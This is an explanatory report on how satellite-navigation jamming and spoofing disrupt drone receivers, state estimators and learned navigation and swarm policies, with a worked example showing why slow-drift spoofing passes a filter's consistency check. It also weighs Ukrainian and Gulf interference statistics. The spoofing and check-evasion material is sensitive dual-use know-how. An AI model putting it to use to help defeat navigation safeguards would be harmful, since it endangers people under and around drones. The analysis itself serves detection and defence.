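# Satellite navigation jamming and spoofing as a cause of failure in learned drone navigation and coordination

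## How does a drone work out its position, and what do jamming and spoofing do to it?

Satellite navigation systems, known as GNSS (global navigation satellite systems), broadcast radio signals that receivers use to work out position and time. GPS is the American system, Galileo the European, GLONASS the Russian and BeiDou the Chinese. Most outdoor drones carry a receiver for one or more of these systems, and their software uses the reported position to hover, follow a route and return home. In a growing body of research, a neural network trained by trial and reward does part of this work. It takes the position as input and selects the manoeuvre for a single drone or for each drone in a group.

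Jamming is radio noise that stops a receiver from using satellite signals. Spoofing is the broadcast of counterfeit satellite signals that make a receiver report a false position or time. Both are now routine around the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. The harm they do to a drone with a learned controller depends on both the neural network and the conventional software between the receiver and the network, which filters out some false readings and lets others through.

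### Four distances, four unknowns

A satellite's signal carries the time at which it left and the data from which a receiver can calculate where the satellite was. The delay on arrival, multiplied by the speed of light, gives a distance. The difficulty is the receiver's clock. Light covers about 300 metres in a microsecond, and the cheap oscillator in a drone's receiver cannot keep time anywhere near that well unaided. Engineers therefore call the measured distance a pseudorange and treat the clock error as one more unknown. In the form that Sanz Subirana, Juan Zornoza and Hernández-Pajares (2011), in *Code Based Positioning (SPS)*, give it, each satellite j supplies one equation:

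Rⱼ − Dⱼ ≈ √[(xⱼ − x)² + (yⱼ − y)² + (zⱼ − z)²] + c·δt

Rⱼ is the pseudorange, (xⱼ, yⱼ, zⱼ) the satellite's position, (x, y, z) the receiver's position, c the speed of light and δt the receiver's clock error. Dⱼ combines the errors that the receiver can model, such as the satellite's own clock offset and atmospheric delays. Errors from reflections off buildings and noise inside the receiver are not included in Dⱼ. Penn State's *The Pseudorange Equation* compares the noise to static on a car radio.

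The receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. It starts from a rough guess, replaces each curved equation with a straight-line approximation around that guess, solves the resulting equations, and repeats from the improved answer. A few rounds are usually enough, even if the first guess is the centre of the Earth. With more than four satellites, the receiver looks for the position and clock error that give the smallest total squared mismatch with the measurements.

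Solving the equations can show whether the pseudoranges agree with one another, but not whether they are correct. If the same length is added to every pseudorange, the clock term absorbs it, so the position does not change and only the reported time is wrong. If the pseudoranges are replaced with a set that fits some other point, the solution is that point, and the mismatches are as small as usual.

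Interfering with the signals is also easy, because they are so faint. They travel more than 20,000 kilometres and can reach the antenna at about −160 decibel-watts, a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt and well below the receiver's own thermal noise, according to Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation*. Each satellite repeats a known code, and a receiver can find the signal only by sliding its own copy of the code along the incoming noise until the two line up. Stronger noise in the same band ruins the match. Civilian signals can also be counterfeited. Their format is public and most of them carry no proof of origin, so a receiver has little to distinguish a real signal from an imitation. Encrypted military codes are harder to imitate, although Psiaki and Humphreys, in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, note that an attacker can still record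 and rebroadcast them.

### What the receiver reports

Under jamming, a receiver's position output gets worse and then stops. Kriezis, Chen and colleagues measured this in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025), using a type of commercial receiver that costs under $400. In the laboratory, once the added noise exceeded the natural background, each further decibel of noise lowered the signal quality by about one decibel. At an organised test in Norway in September 2024, the jamming was usually strong enough to make the receiver lose GPS completely. Weaker jamming scatters the reported positions more widely around the true one. The drone's software can detect these effects because the signal quality falls, the stated error grows and eventually no position arrives.

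In crude spoofing, the receiver calculates a complete position from apparently healthy signals, but the position or time is wrong, usually after a sudden jump. This can happen by accident. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation conference in Portland in 2017 where somebody failed to terminate a signal simulator properly, and numerous smartphones within about ten metres locked on to it and showed the wrong date or time. With five or more satellites there are more equations than unknowns, so a receiver that checks whether the signals agree with each other can reject crudely spoofed signals that don't.

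Slow-drift spoofing moves the reported position gradually, so each step looks plausible and the receiver reports nothing unusual. The false signals at first match the true ones, then lead the receiver away without breaking its tracking. Psiaki and Humphreys explain that the mismatch left after the receiver calculates its position also stays small, because the false distances all fit a single false position.

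A spoofed receiver can report high accuracy even when its time is badly wrong. Baweja (2026), in *A Conditional Timing Protection Level*, examined a recording from the 2024 tests in Norway in which false signals pulled a survey-grade receiver's time about 1.01 milliseconds from the truth. Throughout, the receiver reported a time accuracy of 51 nanoseconds or better, roughly 20,000 times smaller than that error. Light travels some 300 kilometres in a millisecond, yet the computed position hardly moved, because the shift was common to all the signals and the receiver's clock term absorbed it. The receiver does not log its internal clock solution, so Baweja reconstructed it from the raw pseudoranges. The reconstruction is accurate to about 22 nanoseconds, so its errors are far too small to explain the gap.

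Slow drift is the hardest case for a drone, but probably not the most common. Kriezis and colleagues describe most real-world spoofing as untargeted and spread over a wide area, and when an aircraft flies into such an area, its computed position is more likely to jump than to drift slowly. A receiver can also encounter both kinds of interference. On a ship that docked at Haifa, the same team's receiver recorded jamming and spoofing on a single day.

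### The state estimator and its consistency check

Most drones steer by a single estimate of position and motion, which a state estimator, usually a Kalman filter, computes from the satellite receiver's output and other sensor data. ArduPilot and PX4, the two best-known open-source autopilots, both work this way. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* describes the steps in an early version of the filter, which the current filters build on.

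The filter first predicts the drone's motion by dead reckoning. It adds up the turning rates from the gyroscopes to get the drone's orientation, then uses the orientation to express the measured accelerations as north, east and down. It removes gravity and adds up the result once for velocity and again for position. With small, cheap sensors, the errors become too large within a few seconds. The filter also tracks the uncertainty of these estimates, which grows with each prediction step.

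When a satellite position arrives, the filter subtracts its prediction from it. Engineers call the difference the innovation. The filter then corrects its estimate by moving it part of the way towards the reading. In one dimension:

new estimate = prediction + K × innovation, where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prediction, and R is the variance the designer assigns to satellite readings. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 2 metres and the reading 1 metre, K is 4/5, and an innovation of 3 metres moves the estimate by 2.4 metres. Because an error in position usually comes with errors in velocity and tilt, the filter also adjusts its estimates of those and of the gyroscopes' bias. A false satellite position therefore causes errors in these estimates too, even though no satellite measured them.

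Before making the correction, the filter runs a consistency check to see whether the innovation is larger than a set number of standard deviations of P and R combined. In the example, the combined standard deviation is √5, about 2.2 metres, so a limit of three standard deviations is 6.7 metres. The filter would accept a reading 3 metres from the prediction and reject one 100 metres away. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, ArduPilot logs the result as a ratio, and the filter uses the reading if the ratio is below 1 and rejects it if the ratio is above 1.

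This check stops crude spoofing for a few seconds, but a filter that rejected satellite readings forever could not recover when its own prediction was wrong. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* therefore describes a recovery rule in which the filter resets its position and velocity to the satellite values if the disagreement lasts for several seconds. PX4 does much the same by default when it has no other source of position. It also offers a dead-reckoning mode, which avoids such resets while other position or velocity measurements are available. A jump that the check rejects at first can therefore become the drone's estimated position a little later.

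PX4 is also vulnerable at startup, when it has no earlier position to compare against and so cannot automatically recognise false satellite data. According to its documentation, the operator has to notice that the position on the map is wrong. Before using satellite data, PX4 checks its quality, requiring, among other things, at least six satellites and a reported horizontal error under 3 metres. But these figures come from the receiver, and a well-made counterfeit signal can meet the requirements.

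Slow-drift spoofing passes the check because each false reading lies close to the filter's prediction. The filter accepts the reading and shifts its estimate, so the next prediction starts from the shifted position. The motion sensors give some protection, because a displacement without a matching acceleration enlarges the innovation, but their own errors are large enough to hide a gradual displacement.

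The estimator's error then becomes a real displacement. Suppose an autopilot is holding a drone over a fixed point and the position estimate drifts north. The autopilot flies south until the estimate returns to the point, which leaves the drone south of the point by the size of the error. The same can happen in height. Psiaki and Humphreys cite a controlled test in which false GPS signals sent a hovering drone into an unplanned dive.

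As a last resort, the ArduPilot autopilot triggers a failsafe when any two of the compass, position and velocity figures stay over a threshold for one second. In modes that need GPS, the default response is to land. In one logged flight, interference, probably from a nearby radio tower, corrupted the GPS readings and the aircraft switched to landing. However, the failsafe depends on disagreement between sensors, and slow drift causes very little disagreement.

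### Learned policies

A policy is a function that turns observations into actions, and here it is a trained neural network. The observation is the set of numbers the network receives about the world, while the true state is how the world actually is. The difference between them hardly matters when the sensors are accurate, but spoofing works entirely by increasing it.

*Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2025) simulates a single drone that has to reach a goal while avoiding a moving obstacle. A network receives the direction and distance to the goal, a measure of the geometry between drone and obstacle, and the obstacle's velocity. It outputs three numbers, which set how strongly and in what direction a conventional avoidance formula pushes the drone around the obstacle. The drone's own coordinates are subtracted from those of the goal and the obstacle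 to get their relative positions, so an error in the drone's position shifts the goal and the obstacle by the same amount in the opposite direction. The network could therefore turn the wrong way even with perfect coordinates for the obstacle.

The network learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. Collisions and near misses cost points, and so does the distance still to go, while arrival earns a bonus. Panda and Guo trained their policy over 200 simulated flights of up to 500 steps each. A second network, the critic, learns alongside it to produce a value estimate, a prediction of the future reward from a given situation and action:

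Q(o, a) ≈ expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The r terms are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Training adjusts the policy towards actions for which the critic's output is higher. The critic is needed only for training, so the drone can fly without it. Simulation suits this method because crashes do no damage and the simulator holds the true position of every object, so it can score each action exactly. A drone in the field has no such record. In this set-up, the satellite position goes straight to the policy without passing through a state estimator, so the consistency check's protection and complications are both absent.

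Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together, usually in simulation as well. This is harder than training one agent, because each agent's behaviour changes while the others are still learning to respond to it. A common remedy is to give the critic the true state and every agent's actions during training, Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ), while each policy receives only its own observation, πᵢ(oᵢ). After training, the designers discard the critic and each drone flies on its own policy. Cooperation that was learned with a critic that had the true state then depends on what each drone can measure and what its neighbours send by radio.

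Drones can use the positions they radio to each other only if they all express them in the same coordinate system, called a shared frame. Satellite navigation provides one automatically, because a latitude and longitude mean the same to every receiver. In *Analyzing the Impact of GNSS Spoofing*, Ranganathan, Belfki and Closas describe the usual cycle in a distributed swarm, in which each drone estimates its own position, sends it to its neighbours, and calculates its next move from its own data and theirs. A jammed drone has no position to send, while a spoofed drone sends a false one that its neighbours then use. They tested a hand-written algorithm for spreading drones over an area, but a learned policy that takes in neighbours' positions is vulnerable in the same way.

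Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it encounters in use. Networks tend to perform well in situations like those in training and unpredictably in others. The simulated satellite distances in Panda and Guo contained random errors that average out to zero. Spoofing instead produces an offset that persists and may grow, and the training did not reward the policy for coping with one.

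Jamming and spoofing shift the data in different ways. A network has a fixed set of inputs, so when jamming removes the position, other software has to supply a substitute, perhaps the last known position or a dead-reckoned one that gets steadily less accurate. If the policy wasn't trained on such inputs, its response is unpredictable. Under slow-drift spoofing, each observation may be entirely ordinary on its own, such as a goal 40 metres ahead and an obstacle to the left, with thousands like it in the training data. But it no longer corresponds to the true state as it did in training, and a test that looks only for strange inputs can miss that.

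### From signal to motors

The diagram follows one satellite signal through a drone that flies on a learned policy. Position and time both enter at the receiver, and position passes through every later stage. Time usually matters less within a single aircraft, because an estimator such as PX4's aligns its readings using their delays relative to the motion sensors. Satellite time matters more between aircraft, where drones may use it to timestamp messages or take turns on a radio channel.

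```
SATELLITES
   |   faint coded signals
   |   (jamming drowns them, spoofing imitates them)
   v
RECEIVER
   |   solves for x, y, z and clock error
   |   ** POSITION ENTERS **   ** TIME ENTERS **
   v
STATE ESTIMATOR  <---  motion sensors, compass, barometer
   |   predicts, compares, checks consistency, corrects
   |   output: one estimate of position and motion
   v
POLICY  <---  goal, obstacles, messages from other drones
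   |          ** OTHER DRONES' POSITION AND TIME ENTER **
   |   turns the observation into an action
   v
FLIGHT CONTROL AND MOTORS
   |   move the aircraft, and so change its true position
   |
   +--->  back to the receiver and the motion sensors
```

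## How much interference do drones meet in Ukraine and the Middle East?

The fullest public record of drones failing under interference comes from Ukraine, whose Air Force reports each morning on the previous night's Russian raids. Most of the long-range drones in these raids are either Shahed-136s, Iranian-designed propeller-driven attack drones that Russia builds as the Geran-2, or cheap decoys that imitate them. Air defence crews shoot many down. Others disappear from radar, and Ukraine attributes many of these losses to electronic warfare, which covers jamming, spoofing and interference with radio control links. Around the Strait of Hormuz, the main public figure is a count of affected ships, which provides much less evidence about drones.

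### Drones recorded as lost over Ukraine

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported that 45% of Russian drones were “lost” to electronic warfare on the night of 1–2 December 2024. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* presents this as the result of a two-month rise, but the institute compared that night only with 2 October. Two nights are too few to establish a trend, because the mix of drones, their routes and the weather all vary.

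Later counts are larger. The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) adds up ten weeks of figures from official statements and other public reports. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia sets new anti-record, launches 700 drones, missiles at Ukraine* (2025) gives the Air Force's account of the raid on 9 July 2025, the largest up to then. For 2026, Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII* compiles a total for May from Air Force reports checked against other sources, and the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* gives an official total for October. Neither of these two totals lists lost drones separately.

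| Period | Source | Drones launched | Shot down | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | Ukrinform | 105 | 78 | 23 (22%) |
| 1–2 December 2024 | Ukrinform | 110 | 52 | 50 (45%) |
| 1 March–12 May 2025 | Institute for Science and International Security | 7,974 | 4,188 | 2,785 (35%) |
| 9 July 2025 | Interfax-Ukraine | 728 | 296 | 415 (57%) |
| May 2026 | Welsch | 7,503 | 91.5%, by all means | no separate figure |
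| October 2026 | Armed Forces of Ukraine | 6,473 (Shahed types only) | 4,859 (75%), by all means | no separate figure |

Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. VII*, an earlier issue of Welsch's monitor, credits electronic warfare with stopping "up to 60%" of the drones over the whole of July 2025. That is a maximum, so the month's average was presumably lower.

### Why "lost" does not mean spoofed

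In Euromaidan Press' *Russian Armed Forces increasingly deploy unidentified drones alongside Shaheds*, Air Force spokesman Colonel Yurii Ihnat explained that a drone is "location lost" if air surveillance units were tracking it and it then disappeared from radar. He said this usually means that it ran out of fuel or that electronic warfare made it crash. The Air Force adds that any Russian aircraft is only a dot on a screen until somebody examines the wreckage.

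Decoys make the category even harder to interpret. One common type, the Gerbera, has a foam body and is so poorly made that it may crash on its own. In UNN's *90% of Russian-launched drones are shot down*, from March 2025, Ihnat used "locationally lost" as a name for decoys. Of the 99 drones launched in that night's raid, Ukraine shot down 57 and listed another 36 as lost decoys.

Decoys are numerous enough to account for most of the losses. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, estimated that attack drones made up 59% of launches in 2025, which leaves 41% for decoys. Ukraine recorded 35% of all drones as lost that spring, so every lost drone could have been a decoy. This is unlikely, but the published totals don't rule it out. On 9 July, 57% of drones were recorded as lost, and about half of that month's drones were decoys,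 so some of the lost drones were probably armed. However, the decoy share that night may have been higher than the monthly figure, since Anokhin found that big raids usually contain a higher proportion of decoys.

Other organisations often omit this uncertainty when they repeat the numbers. The Air Force described the 415 drones of 9 July as "lost by location/suppressed by electronic warfare". NV's *Biggest Russian drone and missile barrage hits Ukraine overnight* (2025) reported 415 drones suppressed by electronic warfare, and Kyiv Dialogue likewise put the share intercepted electronically at 57%.

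Even if electronic warfare brought a drone down, it is unclear which kind did. Terzi and Khomovska, of the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre, describe a Ukrainian system called Pokrova that relies mainly on spoofing over large areas. An affected drone may keep flying, but on false coordinates. The evidence they give that Pokrova works is indirect. Some drones leave their expected routes, and some people's phones show the wrong location during air-raid alerts. The phone errors are good evidence that somebody was broadcasting false signals, but they don't show which drones followed those signals.

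The evidence that spoofing gives drones a false altitude is weaker. Axe (2025), in *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones*, inferred from videos of a raid on Odesa that spoofing had made some Shaheds overestimate their altitude and so descend gently to the ground or the water. False signals can make a drone descend, but a video of a gentle landing does not show what position the drone's receiver had calculated, and a drone with a failed engine might also glide down.

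The share of drones recorded as lost is also a poor measure of how strong the interference was, because it depends on how many drones the other defences destroy first. Suppose 100 drones approach an area where interference will stop half of those that reach it. If gunners and interceptors destroy 20 on the way, 80 arrive and 40 are lost. If they destroy 60, 40 arrive and 20 are lost. The recorded share falls from 40% to 20%, although the interference has not changed.

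### Interceptors, antennas and new ways of counting

Something like this has probably been happening since 2025, when Ukraine began using large numbers of interceptor drones, small aircraft that chase and destroy other drones. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) reports an Air Force commander's statement that by February 2026 interceptors accounted for 30% of the aerial targets destroyed. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that their combat flights rose by nearly 55% from February to March. Interceptors can suffer from interference too. Terzi and Khomovska list electronic warfare among the main limitations of interceptors, since a crew that loses control of one may have to launch another.

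Russia responded with jet-powered Shaheds. Harasym and colleagues count around 350 launches in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. In October Ukraine stopped 66% of the jets and 89% of the conventional Shaheds. These rates average 75% only if about three-fifths of the Shaheds were jets. Ukraine's results have improved since. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) gives 77% for jets and 91% for other drones in late November. On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate for jets at 80% (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

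The jets probably survive more often because they are faster, not because they navigate better. LB.ua's *How Russia is modernising the weapons used in attacks on civilians* (2026), which reports findings from a Ukrainian state weapons-testing institute, describes their components as similar to those of the Geran-2. At up to 550 km/h, the jets are harder to shoot down and spend less time in any area of interference.

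Russia has also improved its drones' navigation equipment by fitting antennas that weaken signals coming from the direction of the interference. Shaheds carried four-element versions from mid-2023, and later models have 12 or 16 elements. An investigation by The Insider and Nordsint, which Welsch cites, found in May 2026 that Russia was still obtaining modern antennas of this type despite Chinese export restrictions.

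Anokhin credits the 16-element antennas with part of the rise in successful strikes, from about 3% of launches in early 2025 to 17% in December. But Russia was also attacking more places near the front or the border, which shortens flights, and adding live cameras that let operators change a drone's route. The monthly totals don't show how much each change contributed. The first improved antennas did not end losses either, since the 57% loss rate recorded on 9 July 2025 came two years after their introduction.

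Meanwhile, the counting itself has changed:

- Since 8 September 2025, according to Anokhin, official reports have given an approximate number of attack drones within the total. Earlier estimates of the decoy share are rougher.
- The Air Force began to combine drones "shot down/suppressed" in one number, as in Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces destroy 54 Russian UAVs*. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ukrainian War Tracker*, a public dataset built from Air Force posts, likewise has a single category for drones shot down, jammed or lost.
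- Anokhin counts every drone that did not hit a target as an interception, 47,275 out of 54,538 in 2025. In its analysis of the spring, the same institute had kept lost drones separate.
- Drones that crossed a Ukrainian region without striking it could once drop out of the statistics. The Air Force now tracks how many enter and leave each region, its deputy commander explained in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds*.

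The interception rates of 2026 therefore cannot be compared with the shares of drones lost in 2024 and 2025. They include the effects of interference, but the size of those effects cannot be worked out from them. Electronic warfare was still part of the defence. *Ukrainian air defence intercepted over 5,300 aerial targets*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that 476 of almost 500 drones were "shot down or suppressed" in a raid on 2 July.

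Military units report even higher success against the short-range drones used at the front. 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) gives the share as "up to 95%" without explaining how the corps counted. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days* gives a single regiment's own results, and 646 of the 696 were first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video. Breaking the video or control link can defeat such a drone even if it has no satellite receiver, so these figures are weak evidence about satellite navigation.

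### Ships and aircraft near the Strait of Hormuz

Interference in the Gulf became a major problem for shipping during the 2026 war with Iran. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported on 17 November 2026 that the interference was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day.

Such counts are possible because large ships continually broadcast their identity, speed and position by radio, and the position usually comes from a satellite receiver. Spoofing may make a ship appear to sit on an airport runway, or put dozens of ships at one point. A jammed ship's position may freeze or disappear. Analysts can use these tracks to map roughly where and when the interference occurred. The count is imperfect even for ships, because it rises with traffic, a ship anchored in the area for a week may appear in seven daily totals, and some crews falsify their positions or switch off the broadcast to hide where they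 have been.

Airliners provide a similar record because they broadcast their position along with a measure of its quality. A cluster of aircraft reporting poor quality suggests jamming. Spoofing can be harder to detect this way, because a spoofed receiver may still report high accuracy. Airlines also avoid active war zones, so maps made from these broadcasts may be blank where drones fly most.

Height makes a further difference. Radio signals in the satellite bands travel roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a distant transmitter from a low receiver. For a transmitter at ground level and flat surroundings, the distance to the radio horizon is about

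d ≈ 4.1 √h

where d is in kilometres and h is the receiver's height in metres. An antenna 25 metres up a ship's mast has a horizon of about 20 kilometres, a drone at 100 metres one of about 41, and an airliner at 10,000 metres one of about 410. A drone might therefore meet interference that no ship nearby can detect, or fly undisturbed below an airliner that has lost its position.

Ship and aircraft data can show that drones in the region would have to fly through interference, but not how many did so or how many failed. A drone may have other sensors to fall back on or a better antenna than a merchant ship, though a cheap one may have neither.

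### Armed drones that went astray

Russian drones have been documented flying the wrong way, but the causes are less certain. Terzi and Khomovska cite reports that some turned back towards Russia or flew towards Belarus during the attack of 5 September 2024. Petro Chernyk, a Ukrainian military expert quoted by the Institute for the Study of War, attributes such diversions to electronic warfare. *Ukraine downs 52 Russian drones, another 44 veer off course*, published by Ukrinform, reports that the Air Force also attributed diversions to electronic warfare and that one further drone left Ukrainian airspace.

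Spoofing is a reasonable explanation for September 2024, given the timing and the number of drones that turned around at the same time. However, the Institute for Science and International Security found that none of the 7,974 drones in the spring 2025 count returned to Russia or Belarus, so either the effect was not constant or the records are incomplete.

Cases in NATO countries are harder to interpret. On 29 May 2026 a Geran-2 struck a residential building in Galați, a Romanian town near the Ukrainian border, and injured two people. Welsch describes them as the first civilians in a NATO country to be injured by Russian weapons, and counts about 30 earlier or related cases of drone debris on Romanian soil. He does not give a cause for the strike. Russia had been sending drones along the Romanian border to reach Ukrainian targets, so a small navigation error could have caused it, but so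 could damage from air defences or a badly planned route. An Interfax-Ukraine headline from 10 September 2025 reports that eight drones crossed into Poland, but the headline alone does not show whether they were diverted or sent there deliberately.

Drones that get past the defences and still miss may provide more systematic evidence. Welsch puts their share of the drones that Ukraine failed to intercept at 2% in autumn 2025, 17% in April 2026 and 25% in May (about 160 of 634). Interference could produce this pattern, and *Drone Saturation*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes Ukraine's increasing use of electronic warfare to make drones less accurate. However, Welsch connects the trend to the growing number of launches. Outsiders also rarely know what a drone was meant to hit, and Ukraine restricts reporting of damage.

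To show that spoofing diverted a particular drone, investigators would need to compare its planned route and the positions its receiver calculated with radar tracks of its real path. No public account of these incidents includes all three.

### Which of these drones use learned software?

A basic Shahed uses satellite navigation and motion sensors to follow waypoints that its crew programmed before launch, so it does not need a neural network to fly. If spoofing sends it off course, the loss is evidence about the receiver and the state estimator, which a drone with a learned policy would also have, but not about how a trained network responds to a false observation.

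According to LB.ua, some newer versions have carried small Raspberry Pi computers since early 2025, along with modems that pass messages between drones and could support operation in groups. Others have mobile-phone modems that let an operator change the route in flight. This equipment does not prove that a drone uses learned software. A Raspberry Pi can run a small neural network or a few lines of ordinary code, and drones that relay messages may still each follow a fixed route. When a person steers a drone through a camera, its behaviour under interference partly reflects that person's decisions.

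The same goes for matching camera images to a map. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile, a fairly old design, corrects its course with digital images of the terrain. Engineers developed this kind of scene matching long before modern neural networks.

Among the Russian drones, the V2U, a strike drone first recorded in October 2024, has the clearest reported use of AI. The Ukrainian institute found that it had AI components for terminal guidance, which steers the drone towards its target in the last part of the flight. In one case, two V2Us worked with a ZALA reconnaissance drone, which selected targets and relayed signals. After Ukrainian forces shot down the ZALA, both V2Us crashed. The crashes show more directly that the V2Us depended on their relay, though the institute took them as a sign of vulnerability to electronic warfare. They do not show how the V2U's software responds to a false satellite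 position.

Target tracking may be among the learned functions least exposed to spoofing. Software that keeps a target in the centre of a camera image can work from the target's position relative to the drone, without coordinates. A false position matters more on the way to the target, because it may lead the drone to a place where the target is not in view. Merops, an American interceptor system that Ukraine uses against Shaheds, takes over part of the steering in the last seconds. Terzi and Khomovska cite a claim that it had destroyed more than 1,000 Shaheds by November 2025. Crews told them that it was steadier at high speed than other interceptors but that electronic warfare could still affect it. They do not specify whether the automatic guidance is a trained network, or whether the interference affected navigation or the radio link.

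Group coordination is the use closest to multi-agent reinforcement learning, but drones described as a "swarm" may not be coordinated by a learned policy. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, makes software that lets one operator direct several drones that divide a task among themselves. A program can divide the task using a trained policy, hand-written rules for assigning targets, or a mixture, in which a network recognises objects and conventional code decides which drone goes where. A failure under spoofing would have a different explanation in each case. An investigator would need to know which part of the software made the decision, and what positions it had received, before counting the failure as evidence about a learned coordination policy.

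## What does a learned navigation policy do when its position is false?

A false satellite position usually reaches a learned policy through the state estimator, so its effect depends first on what the estimator accepts. The policy then combines the false position with its other inputs, such as a camera image, to choose an action. In simulation, this has led to collisions even when the camera image was accurate. But drones without neural networks also fly off course when their position is wrong, so not every such failure reflects a weakness of learned control.

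### Why a jump fails the consistency check and a drift passes

The earlier one-dimensional filter has a standard deviation of 2 metres for its prediction and 1 metre for its satellite readings. It rejects any reading more than 6.7 metres from its prediction, and each accepted reading moves the estimate four-fifths of the way from the prediction to the reading. To keep the arithmetic simple, the drone in this example is motionless at 0 metres, its motion sensors correctly register no movement, and the two standard deviations stay the same.

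If a false signal suddenly places the drone at 30 metres, the innovation is 30 metres, about 4.5 times the limit. The filter rejects the reading, and the estimate stays at 0 unless the disagreement lasts long enough to trigger a reset. If the false position instead moves away by 1 metre per reading, the filter accepts every reading:

| Reading | False position (m) | Filter's prediction (m) | Innovation (m) | Estimate after correction (m) |
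|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.76 | 1.24 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 9.75 |
| 30 | 30 | 28.75 | 1.25 | 29.75 |

The innovation never exceeds 1.25 metres, less than a fifth of the limit, yet by the thirtieth reading the estimate is almost 30 metres wrong. The check never measures the total error. A full filter also estimates velocity. Once that estimate includes the drift, the filter's predictions move with the false positions and the innovations can become even smaller.

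Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, derives a limit on how wrong the estimate can become. Let ρ be the largest fraction of the old error that can survive one cycle of prediction and correction, and c the most new error that one cycle can add. If eₙ is the error after the nth correction, then

eₙ ≤ ρ·eₙ₋₁ + c

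and, provided ρ is below 1, the error in the long run is at most c / (1 − ρ). In the example, ρ is 0.2. If the motion sensors are perfect, a false displacement of 30 metres adds 0.8 × 30 = 24 metres per cycle, so the limit is 24 / 0.8 = 30 metres. The estimate therefore cannot run far beyond the satellite readings, but it can be as wrong as they are.

Passing the check is also weak evidence that a position is right. *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) explains the logic of the chi-squared test, the usual statistical version of the check. A large discrepancy is significant evidence of an error, possibly from an attack, but a small one means only that there is not enough evidence to conclude that anything is wrong.

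Designers can make the test harder to pass by adding up discrepancies over time. Random errors fall on both sides of zero and tend to cancel, but every innovation in the table has the same sign, so the sum may reveal a drift that single readings do not. *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (2019) describes such a test. When it detects an attack, the software stops using GPS to control the drone, estimates its position from the motion sensors alone and switches to a different control mode.

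A filter can also weight satellite readings by their estimated reliability instead of accepting or rejecting them outright. Panda and Guo (2026), in *Belief-Adaptive Online Autonomy for Quadrotor UAV Navigation under GNSS Degradation*, propose a filter that keeps a running estimate of that reliability. They designed it for reflections, blocked signals and delays in cities. It updates the estimate from its own consistency signals, so a drift that kept the innovations small would probably keep the estimated reliability high as well.

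### What the estimator outputs under jamming

When jamming removes the satellite signal, the filter continues by dead reckoning, and its uncertainty grows because no reading arrives to reduce it. Engelsman and Klein (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Control on Quadrotor State Manifolds via Anisotropic Covariance Filtering*, give the standard rule:

P(next) = F·P·Fᵀ + Q

P holds the variances of the estimated position and motion, F describes how errors carry forward from one step to the next (a velocity error, for example, becomes a position error), and Q is the variance added for disturbances the filter does not model. The actual error can also grow quickly. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration causes a position error of ½ × 0.05 × t², which is 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute.

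The policy still receives a false position as ordinary coordinates. The growing uncertainty in that position is stored separately, and many policies do not receive it. The policy in Panda's experiments takes twelve numbers: three each for the relative position of the nearest obstacle, the relative position of the goal, the obstacle's velocity and the drone's own velocity. None of them indicates how accurate the others are.

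If the estimator stops supplying a position, the result depends on what the software between the estimator and the network sends instead. If it repeats the last position, the distance to the goal stays constant while the camera image keeps changing, a combination that would not occur in training with accurate positions. If it sends NaN, the computer's code for a missing number, the network will usually output NaN as well. Sending zeros may be worse, because a distance of zero normally means that the drone has reached its goal.

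Designers can prevent some of this by training the policy on missing positions or by adding an input that marks them as missing. The spoofing experiments below supplied false positions, so they do not show how policies behave when the position is missing.

### Field tests without a learned policy

In June 2012, false GPS signals sent a hovering drone into a dive during a field test at White Sands Missile Range (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012, *Drone Hack*). The drone, a Hornet Mini rotorcraft weighing about 4.5 kilograms, used a Kalman filter to combine GPS with an altimeter, a magnetic compass and motion sensors. It was hovering about 18 metres above the ground when the counterfeit signals took over its receiver and gave it a false velocity. The filter's position estimate moved away from the hover point, and the flight controller responded by flying the drone in the opposite direction.

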